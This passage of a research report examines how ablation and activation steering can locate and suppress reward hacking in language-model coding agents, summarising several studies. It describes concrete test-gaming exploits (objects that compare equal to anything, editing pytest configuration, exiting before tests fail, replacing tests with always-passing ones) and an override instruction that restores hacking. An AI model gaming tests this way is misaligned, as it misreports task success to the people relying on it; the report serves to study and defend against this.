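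Directional ablation removes one direction from the residual stream instead. If h is the stream's vector at some token and v is a direction of length 1, the new vector is:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

The product v · h measures how far h extends along v, and the formula subtracts that much of v from h. For example, let h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). Then v · h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and h′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The new vector has no component along v, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The part of h at right angles to v stays the same.

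A later layer can write the direction back into the residual stream, so researchers often repeat the subtraction at every layer and token position. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) does this with a direction that separates positive from negative emotion. Removing it made three language models less accurate at judging the sentiment of film reviews, while removing random directions did not.

The ablation formula gives the same result for v and −v, so if one end of a direction represents hacking and the other represents declining to hack, ablation removes both. The cap that Meek and colleagues used acts on only one end.

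Ablating a head removes all the kinds of information that head writes, but leaves the output of other components in place. Directional ablation removes one kind of information from every component that has written it up to that layer, including the token embedding. If directional ablation lowers the hack rate, the direction matters at that layer, but any of the earlier heads or MLPs may have produced it. To test whether one head's contribution to the direction matters, a researcher can remove the direction from that head's output and leave the rest of the stream unchanged.

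### Why a null result is ambiguous

If ablating a head leaves the hack rate unchanged, the head may play no part in hacking, or another head may do the same job. Suppose a model hacks whenever the hacking token's logit exceeds the honest token's, and call the difference the hack's lead. Heads A and B can each add 3 to the lead, and the rest of the model contributes −2. The table shows two versions of this invented circuit, one where both heads are always active and one where head B is a backup that becomes active only when head A is ablated.

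| Heads removed | Hack's lead, both heads always active | Hack's lead, B only a backup | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 1 | hack |
| A | 1 | 1 | hack |
| B | 1 | 1 | hack |
| A and B | −2 | −2 | honest answer |

Only removing both heads stops the hack, so removing one head at a time would wrongly rule out both. Measuring the lead instead of the hack rate solves this problem when both heads are always active, because removing either one lowers the lead from 4 to 1. It does not help when one head is a backup for the other, because the lead stays at 1 after removing either head.

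Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that measurements of single components in the intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. GPT-2 small has something close to such a backup for the name-completion task. When Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads that copy the right name, that name's lead over the wrong one, originally 2.57, changed by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensated. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

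Testing every pair of heads would find a two-head circuit like the one in the table, but a model with 2,400 heads has almost 2.9 million pairs. Gong and colleagues instead start from a group of heads already known to matter. They measure the effect of removing each other head twice, once with the known group in place and once without it, and rank the heads by how much larger the effect is without the group. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. To apply this method to reward hacking, researchers would first need a group of heads known to promote it.

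Directions can overlap in a similar way. *HARVE* (2026) removes hacking directions from reward models that give high scores to flawed answers. These directions partly overlap with a direction for writing style. Removing only the style part, or only the rest, brought limited gains. Removing the whole direction raised the reward model's accuracy at picking the better answer of a pair by 16.7 percentage points on the targeted types of hack and by 2.1 points on others. Finding no effect from removing one part of a direction is therefore weak evidence that the whole direction has no effect.

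### How much self-repair researchers have measured

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) removed one layer at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport an athlete plays. When they removed an attention layer in the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in the top answer's logit. Some of this came from a later attention layer that increased its contribution, and the rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's logit but lowered it less once that answer had weakened. McGrath and colleagues warn that a small ablation effect does not show that a component is unimportant.

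Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurement to single heads and ordinary text. They compared the change in the right token's logit with the change in what the head itself adds to that logit:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, though its size varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the head's lost contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

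Possibly 30% of the measured self-repair came from normalisation alone. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions count for more. In the small model Pythia-160M, on the tokens where one head contributed most, zero ablation of that head shrank this number every time, and resample ablation did so 91% of the time.

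Newer measurements show less self-repair in larger models, at least on one task. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) studied name completion in six Pythia models trained on the same data. It compared them at the point where the removed heads' direct contributions added up to 0.5 logits. In the 410-million-parameter model, the other components made up for slightly more than the whole loss. In the 12-billion-parameter model, they made up for only about a quarter of it, and 0.38 of the 0.5 logits reached the output.

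Gupta and colleagues trace part of the difference to heads that lower the logit of a name the model is about to predict. Before any ablation, these heads reduced the correct name's lead by about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest. They suppress the name less when the model's preference for it weakens, which can offset much more of an ablation's effect in the smallest model. If the same pattern holds for reward hacking, single-head ablation should be more informative in large models, but completing a name is much simpler than attempting a coding task.

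Ahmad and colleagues argue more generally that most apparent self-repair is not a response to damage. Suppose a head adds 3 to a logit and a later neuron always subtracts a third of whatever the head adds. Together they contribute 3 − 1 = 2. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 3. The neuron seems to have repaired a third of the loss, although the way it responds to the head has not changed. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

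They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. They intervened at several strengths on the one or two neurons that contributed most to the verdict, and measured how 81 later directions responded. For 68 of them, the contribution changed linearly with the strength of the intervention, with a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. A component that switched on only after the signal disappeared would have produced a bend instead of a straight line.

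Dormant backups could still exist alongside the counterweights. The straight-line relationship holds for doses between −1 and +1, but Gong and colleagues used zero ablation, which can go well beyond this range. Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads on name completion in GPT-2 small. Seven behaved as counterweights, and the other three remain unexplained.

Ablating a head measures the net effect of removing it, including how the rest of the model reacts to its absence. A developer who wants to reduce hacking cares about this net effect, but it often underestimates how strongly the head promotes hacking in the intact model.

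### When removal damages the model generally

Ablation can also make a component look more important for hacking than it is, because general damage to the model's coding ability lowers the hack rate too.

Huang's experiment on GPT-2 small shows how hard it can be to exclude this. After correcting the code, Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for a randomly chosen head, so the selected heads mattered for copying.

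Huang then removed the same heads while the model answered arithmetic questions. The effect was larger on copying than on arithmetic by 0.139, but about 8% of random groups of heads showed a difference at least as large. In a second run with more examples, the difference fell to 0.056, and about 27% of random groups matched it. The heads may therefore support processing that many tasks need. Four of the five heads were in the first two layers.

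GPT-2 small answered none of the arithmetic questions correctly even before ablation, so its accuracy could not fall. Huang detected the damage from ablation only because the log-probability of the right answer could still change. Similarly, removing even an important head can hardly lower a hack rate that is already close to zero. For the same reason, a test for lost coding ability needs tasks that the intact model usually solves.

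### Removing the PRIME directions

Beigi and colleagues checked whether ablating three directions linked to reward hacking caused general damage. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The proxy reward came from tests run by the Python tool pytest. The model could exploit the tests in three known ways: return an object that counts as equal to anything, alter the file that configures pytest, or end the program before a test could fail. An attempt counted as a hack if its proxy reward was at least 0.8 and its true reward was below 0.1. The share of solutions that passed the true check peaked at 49% near step 100 of training, then fell to 12%, while the hack rate rose to about 65%.

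At intervals during training, Beigi and colleagues showed the model finished solutions and asked whether each solved the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how to pass such tests without solving the task. Two other language models scored the answers. By about step 27 the model could judge correctness, by step 47 it could predict what the tests would accept, and by step 103 it could reason about exploits. Sustained hacking, meaning a rate of at least 25% at two successive checks, began only around step 164. Beigi and colleagues call the three abilities together PRIME.

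Beigi and colleagues then fitted a direction for each ability to the model's activations just before it answered. The directions for judging correctness, predicting the proxy and reasoning about exploits became readable around layers 22, 28 and 34 respectively. On held-out examples, each direction ranked a case where the ability was present above one where it was absent 85% to 90% of the time. For the ablation, they used one layer per direction, chosen on validation data.

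Removing all three directions together lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points. Coding accuracy, measured on tasks that mention no evaluator, barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.59. Beigi and colleagues repeated the ablation with three kinds of control, and each lowered the hack rate by less:

- random directions, which show the effect of removing any direction at all;
- directions fitted after shuffling the labels, which show what the fitting procedure produces without real information about the abilities;
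- a direction that predicts success at coding, which shows how far damage to coding skill could explain the result.

Removing a random direction is a weak control because it changes very little. In a residual stream of 5,000 numbers, a random direction carries on average one five-thousandth of an activation's squared length. Removing the coding-success direction is a much stronger control. It cut accuracy from 0.61 to 0.44, but reduced hacking by less than removing the PRIME directions did. Loss of coding ability is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 26-point drop.

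However, the ablation also led to more ordinary failures, which satisfy neither the tests nor the task, and fewer solutions that passed the tests through honest but incomplete work. The three directions therefore seem to affect how the model responds to an evaluator even when it isn't cheating. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the directions are causally involved in this behaviour but that removing them is not a clean mitigation.

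Much of the hacking also remained after the ablation. If the hacking rate started at the 65% reached at the end of training, a drop of 26 points would leave it at 39%. Because the directions were removed together, the result does not show how much each one contributed. An honest agent also needs to judge correctness, so removing the correctness direction might account for some of the extra failures.

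A separate experiment shows that a model can keep these abilities while rarely hacking. At about step 180, when the hack rate was 40%, Beigi and colleagues switched a copy of the model to the true reward. Its hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the share of known hacks on which it showed all three abilities stayed near 73%. When they restored the exploitable reward after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Understanding an exploit is evidently not enough to make the model use it, and whether it does may depend on parts of the network outside these directions.

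The abilities were also not specific to one loophole. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes in further copies, the model switched to the remaining one, which then accounted for 85% to 91% of its hacks.

### Training a model so that hacking is removable

Ablation works much better when training has confined hacking to a known set of parameters. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) added two groups of new neurons to every MLP of Qwen3-8B, one to keep and one to delete after training. They trained the model on Countdown-Code, the puzzle in which it submits its own test along with its solution. A monitor flagged only one kind of cheating, in which the model replaced the test with one that always passes.

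When the monitor flagged an attempt, Ward and colleagues updated only the neurons they planned to delete. Otherwise they also updated the neurons they planned to keep. They also trained the model with only the neurons they planned to keep switched on, using programming problems that offered no way to cheat. Before the deletion, the model used the flagged hack in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, the rate of all hacks fell to nearly zero, including kinds the monitor could not detect. The model's solve rate on a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible was also about 16 percentage points higher than before this training.

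Penalising the flagged attempts worked less well. The model stopped replacing the test but instead removed one of the test's checks in about 26% of attempts. In another comparison, Ward and colleagues updated both groups of neurons on every attempt and then deleted the same group as before. That model still hacked about 22% of the time, so deleting the neurons removed the behaviour only when training had directed it to them.

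## Steering: pushing the model along a hacking direction

Steering can push a model's activations along a direction, either towards hacking or towards honest behaviour. It can go further than directional ablation, which only removes what the activations already contain along that direction. Neither method needs a matching run.

If steering along a direction lowers the hack rate, this shows that the direction can change the behaviour, but not that the model ordinarily uses it when it hacks.

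### Building a direction

The most common method is a difference of means. The researcher averages the activations on text where the model hacks, does the same for text where it does not, and subtracts one average from the other.

Meek and colleagues built such a direction from 24 of Qwen3.5-27B's attempts at impossible tasks. Another language model labelled the hacking and declining sentences. Its hacking labels agreed with human labels at an F1 score of 0.784, so the direction rests on somewhat noisy data. Attempts at different tasks differ in many ways unrelated to hacking, so the researchers compared sentences only within the same attempt. They subtracted the mean activation of an attempt's other sentences from the mean of its hacking sentences, then averaged over attempts to get a vector v_h. The same procedure for declining sentences gave v_d. The final direction is:

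u = (v̂_h − v̂_d) / ‖v̂_h − v̂_d‖

A hat marks a vector rescaled to length 1, and the denominator rescales the result to length 1 as well. Adding u pushes the model towards hacking, and subtracting it pushes the model towards declining.

Subtracting the declining vector v̂_d from the hacking vector v̂_h cancels what the two kinds of sentence have in common. Suppose, as an invented example, that activations have two entries, one for being about to act and one for being inclined to cheat. If v̂_h = (0.8, 0.6) and v̂_d = (0.8, −0.6), the difference is (0, 1.2). Scaled to length 1, this gives u = (0, 1), which is nonzero only in the cheating entry. In Qwen3.5-27B the two vectors had a cosine of 0.35 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), so they partly overlapped.

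A researcher can also find a direction by optimisation. Meek and colleagues took 108 sentences in which the model committed to a hack and paired each with six honest alternatives, such as a promise to "honestly submit" if the task is impossible. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted only the steering vector, using two losses:

loss of an honest sentence = −Σ log p

loss of a hacking sentence = −Σ log(1 − p)

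Here p is the probability the steered model gives to each token of the sentence, and the sum runs over its tokens. The optimiser minimises the total of max(0, loss − 5)² over all sentences. A sentence whose loss is below 5 adds nothing to the total, which prevents the optimiser from making a few examples incoherent.

The vector u was easier to interpret than the optimised vectors. Meek and colleagues used the J-lens, which gives the words most associated with a direction. For u, the words at the hacking end included "trick" and "disguised", and those at the other end included the Chinese for "confirm" and "correct". The words for the optimised vectors had no clear theme, although one of these vectors reduced hacking more reliably than u did.

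### Addition, capping and flooring

Let v be a direction of length 1, h the residual stream at some token, and p = v · h the projection of h onto v. Meek and colleagues used three operations:

- addition: h′ = h + s v, which changes the projection to p + s;
- capping: h′ = h − max(0, p − τ) v, which lowers the projection to τ if it is above τ;
- flooring: h′ = h + max(0, τ − p) v, which raises the projection to τ if it is below τ.

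The number s sets the strength of addition, and τ is a threshold. The table shows the new projection for two invented tokens, with directional ablation for comparison.

| Projection before | Add −2 | Cap at 0 | Floor at 0 | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Addition shifts every token by the same amount, including tokens unrelated to hacking. On ImpossibleBench, the UC San Diego thesis *Steering Away From Shortcuts* subtracts a cheating direction, which is the same as adding it with a negative s.

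*The Assistant Axis* (2026) introduced capping to keep chat models in their usual assistant persona. Its formula sets a minimum projection, so it counts as a floor in this report. With that minimum set from the range of projections in ordinary use, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on capability tests.

Meek and colleagues had another reason to cap the projection onto u. Its maximum over the tokens just before an agent edited a file predicted a hacking edit better than its average did. If short spikes in the projection precede a hack, removing only those spikes may be enough to prevent it.

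### Changing the behaviour without explaining it

Steering can produce the right output without recreating the activations that normally lead to it. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this on two simple tasks, including translating English words into Spanish. They gave a model worked examples with the answers shuffled, then tried to restore the correct behaviour by steering at one layer.

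The steering vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the shuffled and correct prompts' activations in a Qwen model, and 26 times as long in a Llama model. At those lengths, they had 54% (Qwen) and 82% (Llama) of the effect of patching in the correct activations at the steered layer and every later one. When Shih and colleagues shortened the vectors to the length of the typical difference, the effect fell below 2%. Patching the correct activation into the steered layer alone also did almost nothing. The long vectors therefore changed the answer by some means other than restoring the model's usual state at that layer.

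A separate experiment by Shih and colleagues shows what stronger evidence would look like. They trained a model to track a state through a series of moves, writing down each step. They edited the activation that held the current state, left the written text unchanged, and looked at the next step. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits. When they changed the move, the answer changed to match.

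An equivalent experiment for reward hacking would edit the model's representation of the value a test expects, then check whether the special case the model writes contains the new value. The steering experiments on hacking measure only whether the model hacks more or less.

Success with one direction also does not rule out others. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) prove in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that, for small edits, many vectors can have exactly the same effect. For example, if the second entry of an activation has no effect on later layers, steering by (1, 0) and by (1, 5) gives the same output. Their experiments are less conclusive. In a Llama model, two sentiment vectors pointing in partly opposite directions (cosine −0.54) led to similar sentiment scores, but this would also happen if neither vector had much effect.

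A researcher should at least compare the chosen direction with random ones of the same length. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) does this for a direction that represents whether a user wants feedback on a text or just an acknowledgement. Steering along it changed how often the models gave feedback, and none of 48 random directions had as large an effect. In the experiments by Shih and colleagues, the Llama model responded only to the vector for the right task, but the Qwen model responded at least as strongly to three other structured vectors of the same length, and less strongly to a random one. Comparing only with random directions may therefore be too easy a test.

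### Steering Qwen3.5-27B on impossible tasks

Meek and colleagues report the most detailed steering results on reward hacking. They tested Qwen3.5-27B on 30 tasks from the conflicting variant of ImpossibleBench and on the 30 solvable originals, with two attempts at each task. The model had hacked 10 of the impossible tasks in earlier attempts, and they drew the other 20 at random from those it had not hacked. They steered at layer 35 on every token of the model's reasoning.

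The table gives the main results, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Intervention | Hack rate | Honest submissions | Originals solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% (18–37) | 60% | 75% (65–83) |
| Cap u at 0 | 10% (5–18) | 67% | 75% (65–83) |
| Cap u at −4 | 5% (2–12) | 78% | 77% (67–84) |
| Cap u at −8 | 3% (1–10) | 72% | 77% (67–84) |
| Cap u at −12 | 0% (0–4) | 75% | 72% (61–80) |
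| Cap u at −16 | 0% (0–4) | 85% | 73% (63–82) |
| Add −2 along u | 3% (1–10) | 80% | 72% (61–80) |
| Add −4 along u | 2% (0–7) | 88% | 70% (60–79) |
| Add −6 along u | 0% (0–4) | 78% | 77% (67–84) |
| Add −8 along u | 0% (0–4) | 77% | 70% (60–79) |
| Add 16 along the optimised vector | 0% (0–4) | 92% | 82% (72–88) |
| Written rules in the prompt | 2% (0–7) | 78% | 77% (67–84) |

Every version of steering in the table greatly reduced hacking. But with 60 attempts per setting, the difference between 5% and 3% is a single attempt. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because they treat the two attempts at each task as independent.

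The solve rates show no clear loss of coding ability, but they don't rule out a moderate one. A solve rate of 70% has an interval of 60% to 79%, which is compatible with no change and with a drop of 15 points. The model did worse in one setting outside the table, solving 63% of the originals when the optimised vector was capped at −8.

Not all the prevented hacks became honest submissions. Without steering, 13% of attempts were neither successful hacks nor honest submissions, for example because the agent never submitted. This share rose to 25% under a cap at −12 and to 23% under the strongest addition along u.

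Meek and colleagues also built a direction from sentences in which the model cited rules against reward hacking. Adding it reduced the hack rate to 3%. Flooring worked less well, with hack rates of 22%, 20% and 10% as the threshold rose.

The rules themselves were about as effective as steering. They ban special-casing and tell the model to report contradictory tests. Placing them at the end of the system message cut the hack rate to 2% without editing any activations. Meek and colleagues argue that prompts are easier to undo than steering, and found that a short instruction from the "task owner" to disregard such rules brought back most of the hacking. They did not report steered attempts with the same instruction, so their results do not show that steering would hold up better.

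### Hacking less or submitting sooner

Steering away from hacking along u also pushes the model partly towards finishing the task, because Meek and colleagues asked the labelling model to mark sentences as declining if they reject a hack in favour of submitting an honest but failing solution. Hacking sentences also tend to come just before the agent acts, but declining sentences were more closely tied to finishing, and the subtraction that produced u cancels only what the two kinds share equally.

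To measure this, the researchers built a second direction, e, for being close to the next action. They contrasted tokens 20 to 60 positions before the end of a stretch of reasoning with tokens more than 200 positions before it, excluding stretches that contained hacking or declining sentences. The cosine between u and e was −0.24, so the declining end of u points partly towards acting.

This matters because an agent that submits early has less time to think of a hack. The solve rate is only a partial check, since the test environment accepts up to ten submissions, so an agent that submits too early can try again.

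The other outcomes suggest that u does not work mainly by making agents finish sooner. If it did, fewer attempts should have ended with neither a successful hack nor an honest submission, but in most settings this share stayed the same or rose. The overlap between e and u is also small. Their cosine is −0.24, so e accounts for about 6% of u's squared length, although a small component can have a large effect on behaviour.

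Steering with e alone, and with u after removing its e component, would answer the question directly. Meek and colleagues constructed both directions but did not report steering with either.

The problem is worse for the optimised vector. All six honest alternatives used to train it for ImpossibleBench mention submitting, so the vector may have learned to make the model submit as well as avoid cheating. With this vector, as few as 5% of attempts ended in neither a successful hack nor an honest submission.

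### The missing random-direction control

Meek and colleagues did not steer with random directions or directions fitted to shuffled labels. The steered model can still program, since it solves the original tasks, but a random push of the same size could also make it less likely to pursue a complicated hack over dozens of turns.

Results from a related model show why this control is worth running. The forum post *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes steering Qwen3.6-27B at layer 36 along a direction that separates prompts promising an automated grader from prompts promising a human one. A commenter repeated some of the tests with a random vector of the same length. In a scenario where the model can leak information, it did so 94% of the time with the random vector subtracted and 48% with it added. The random vector had much less effect on a measure of gaming on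 School of Reward Hacks, which went from 17 to 14, compared with 5 to 32 between the two ends of the original direction.

Pushing the model along a random direction can therefore affect one behaviour a lot and another very little, so the ImpossibleBench results need their own random-direction control. The random directions that Beigi and colleagues ablated cannot serve as that control because they come from a different model and different layers.

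A direction may affect hacking more than random directions do without being specific to hacking. For example, steering along directions for emotions also changes how often Claude hacks.

### Transfer to writing tasks and stories

Meek and colleagues next tested their vectors on 309 non-coding prompts from School of Reward Hacks, after using 91 others to choose the steering strengths. A judge model marked whether each answer was a hack and whether it was degenerate, meaning empty, unfinished or stuck in a loop.

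| Intervention | Hack rate | Honest and complete | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% | 4% |
| Add −24 along u | 28% | 72% | 1% |
| Add 20 along the optimised vector | 23% | 67% | 11% |
| Add 24 along a retrained optimised vector | 12% | 82% | 6% |
| Add 28 along the retrained vector | 6% | 83% | 11% |

The direction u transferred only partly. At three times the largest strength used in the coding tests, it removed a third of the hacking, whereas it had removed all of it on ImpossibleBench. The lower hacking rates came from a vector that Meek and colleagues retrained with new honest alternatives, which mention refusing to cheat but not submitting. At the retrained vector's highest strength, the share of degenerate answers rose from 4% to 11%, so some of the fall in hacking came with broken answers.

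Steering along u also affected lying in fiction. The model wrote short stories in which a character has to answer an awkward question, such as whether a stereo worked before its owner posted it. Averaged over six stories, the character lied in 33% of versions without steering, 56% with the strongest push towards hacking and 27% with the strongest push away. In one story, about a job interview, the push away raised lying from 70% to 90%. The averages suggest that the direction represents something broader than test-gaming, perhaps a general tendency towards trickery. The experiment follows a design by Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues in *Monitoring and Discovering Reward Hacking with Internal Representations during LLM Evaluations* (2026), who, as Meek and colleagues describe it, steered a model towards hacking while it wrote stories about someone taking a test.

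In the forum post on automated grading, steering Qwen3.6-27B towards a human grader made it game the scoring less on School of Reward Hacks but hack more on ImpossibleBench. The post lists the ImpossibleBench result among its less certain ones. Its suggested explanation is that the model expected a person to read its code, since it often explained openly why it had cheated.

### Removing a shortcut direction or penalising it in training

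Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, built a "shortcut" direction from 60 pairs of sentences about everyday settings, with no examples of hacked code. In a pair about a support desk that rewards staff for closing tickets, one sentence describes a plan to close tickets without fixing anything, and the other describes a plan to fix the problem. The direction is the average difference in activations between the two sentences in each pair. The sentences still describe gaming a metric, so the direction is less general than its name suggests.

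They then trained two small models, Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B, by reinforcement learning on programming problems, and let them rewrite the function that runs the tests. At first the models wrote replacement tests that their own solutions failed. After a period of honest attempts, they learned to replace the tests with print statements that always succeed.

The shortcut direction separated these hacks from other attempts with an AUC of 97.0, so a randomly chosen hack had a higher projection onto it than a randomly chosen non-hack 97% of the time. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 51 and 57, where 50 is chance. These comparisons rule out simple differences of style as the explanation, but the direction may still be detecting test code, which every hack of this kind contains.

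Wu and Tang used the direction in two ways. In the first, they capped the activations' component along the direction at 0 whenever the model generated an attempt during training. In the second, they left the activations unchanged and reduced the reward of attempts that scored high on the direction. The table shows the hack rates after training, including those for a version in which another language model judged which attempts to penalise.

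| Training method | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Direction removed during generation | 72.3% | 53.4% |
| Penalty subtracted from the reward | 64.8% | 47.8% |
| Penalty multiplied into the reward | 24.9% | 15.1% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 23.6% |

Removing the direction reduced hacking by about 26 to 28 percentage points, but most of the hacking remained. Wu and Tang suggest that the models learned during training to hack without that direction. Qwen3.5-27B could not learn this in the experiments by Meek and colleagues because its weights stayed fixed.

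The multiplied penalty reduced hacking far more, and its formula suggests why:

new reward = reward × (1 − α σ(z)), if z > 0

Here z is how far an attempt's shortcut score lies above its group's average, in standard deviations, and σ maps z to a number between 0 and 1. A successful hack earns 3.5 points, and a wrong solution that compiles earns 0.5. For z = 1, σ(z) is 0.73. With α = 1, the hack earns 3.5 × (1 − 0.73) = 0.9 points, more than the wrong solution. With α = 2, the value Wu and Tang chose, it earns 3.5 × (1 − 1.46) = −1.6 points. Phi-4-mini's hack rate was 84.0% with α = 1 and 24.9% with α = 2.

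The penalty's success is weak evidence that the direction causes hacking, because the penalty uses the direction only as a detector. The judge model, which reads no activations, did nearly as well. The evidence for a causal role comes from removing the direction during generation, but Wu and Tang do not report comparing this with removing a random direction.

The honest solve rate on the main programming benchmark also recovered only partly. Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of test problems after unrestricted training, 6.1% with the direction removed and 12.0% with the multiplied penalty. A model that never had access to the tests solved 15.2%.

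### Steering agents that can choose an easy grader

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, studied agents' actions rather than written answers. The agents carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text world to which the researchers added explicit ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that a task is complete. They used versions of a Qwen model fine-tuned on different mixtures of ordinary data and School of Reward Hacks, and steered them by subtracting a hacking direction at strength 0.25.

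Steering at every token reduced the score earned without completing the task by 2.2 points in the mixed-data version with the largest share of hacking data, 2.0 points in a version with less, and 0.8 points in the version with the least. The agents also chose the easy grader less often. These are selected results, and Wilhelm and Kao state that the effect was not universal. Steering only when a monitor's score passed a threshold had less consistent effects. Wilhelm and Kao treat the experiment as a test of whether the direction matters to behaviour, and do not propose it as a safeguard.

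Their measurements without steering show that an internal hacking signal can be only loosely related to hacking actions. The version trained only on hacking examples had the highest average score on their activation monitor, 0.97 out of 1, but took an exploiting action in 1.9% of steps. The version trained on the strongest mixture had an average score of 0.89 and exploited in 45% of steps. How much hacking accompanies the signal can depend on the fine-tuning and on what the agent can do at each step, so a steering effect measured in one version of a model, or in one environment, may not appear in another.

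## Strength: why doubling an intervention does not double its effect

A dose-response curve plots a behaviour, such as the hack rate, against the strength of an intervention. If the curve were a straight line through the unsteered rate, one further measurement would predict all the others. Most measured curves bend, in one of three typical ways:

- flat then abrupt: the hack rate barely moves up to some strength, then changes over a narrow range;
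- saturating: the first increases in strength have a large effect and later ones add little, often because the rate is already near 0% or 100%;
- reversing: the behaviour becomes more frequent up to a peak, then less frequent.

Testing an intervention at one strength cannot distinguish these shapes. A null result may come from the flat part of a curve, and two equal results may lie on either side of a peak. Saturation is a problem in the steering results on ImpossibleBench because the weakest addition that Meek and colleagues report cut the hack rate to 3%, so stronger ones could hardly lower it further.

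### Normalisation

Normalisation rescales the residual stream to a roughly fixed length before a model component uses it, so the effect of an added vector depends on its share of the rescaled total. Suppose an activation has a norm (length) of 100, and a researcher adds a vector of length a at right angles to it. The sum has length √(100² + a²). After the sum is rescaled to length 1, the added vector has length a/√(100² + a²) and the original activation has length 100/√(100² + a²).

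| Length of the push | Component from the push | Component from the original activation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 400 | 0.97 | 0.24 |

Making the push five times as long, from 10 to 50, increases its component about 4.5 times, but making it four times as long, from 100 to 400, increases the component only 1.4 times. Meanwhile, the original activation, which carries the information about the task, shrinks to a quarter of its former share.

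*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that if a researcher steers every token and keeps increasing the strength, the model's logits approach values that depend only on the steering vector, whatever the prompt. An agent in that state cannot hack because it no longer responds to the coding task.

Later layers can also weaken an injected vector. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) followed one through the network and found that its projection decayed roughly exponentially from layer to layer. Later components must therefore have cancelled part of it, so the strength a researcher sets holds only at the layer where they inject the vector.

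### From logits to choices

The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. With two candidate tokens, one honest and one hacking, the probability of the hack depends only on d, its lead over the honest token:

probability of the hack = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Leads of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 give probabilities of hacking of 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Each step adds 2 to the lead, but the outer steps raise the probability by 10 points and the inner ones by 38. A model that always picks the highest-scoring token changes even more abruptly, going from never hacking to always hacking as the lead passes 0.

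Attention heads also use softmax, to divide their attention between positions. If a head divides its attention between two positions, raising the score of one by 4 can increase that position's weight from 2% to 50%. If that position holds the value a faulty test checks for, the head will pass on much more of that value.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived an S-shaped curve for the probability of a concept as a function of steering strength in a simplified model. They then steered real models towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil and lying, and had another model judge whether each concept appeared in the text. Most of the curves were roughly S-shaped. They also note that counting sampled answers can miss an early effect, because a token can become many times more likely and still be too rare to appear. So the hack rate can be zero at two strengths even when the probability of hacking differs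 between them, and the logits could show that difference.

An intervention's effect also depends on where the model starts on the curve. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) found that steering models away from corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, had a strong effect, while steering towards it had a smaller one. The models were already highly corrigible, so they had little room to become more so.

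### Many chances to hack

The coding attempts that Meek and colleagues studied lasted up to 120 turns, and a single hack is enough for an attempt to count. If an agent hacks with probability p on each turn, independently of the other turns, the probability of at least one hack is:

1 − (1 − p)^120

| Probability per turn | Probability over 120 turns |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% |
| 1% | 70% |
| 2% | 91% |
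| 5% | 99.8% |

An intervention that halves the probability per turn from 2% to 1% lowers the hack rate by 21 points. One that halves it from 5% to 2.5% lowers the hack rate by only 5 points, to 95%, and might look like a failure.

Softmax and repetition over turns can also combine to make equally large changes in the lead appear to have different effects. Raising the lead by 2.3 multiplies the odds of a hack by ten, and lowering it by 2.3 divides them by ten. Suppose the hack rate starts at 1% per turn, which gives 70% over a whole attempt. Lowering the lead by 2.3 reduces the whole-attempt rate to 11%, a fall of 59 points. Raising it by 2.3 increases that rate to nearly 100%, a gain of 30 points, so the reduction appears to have twice the effect.

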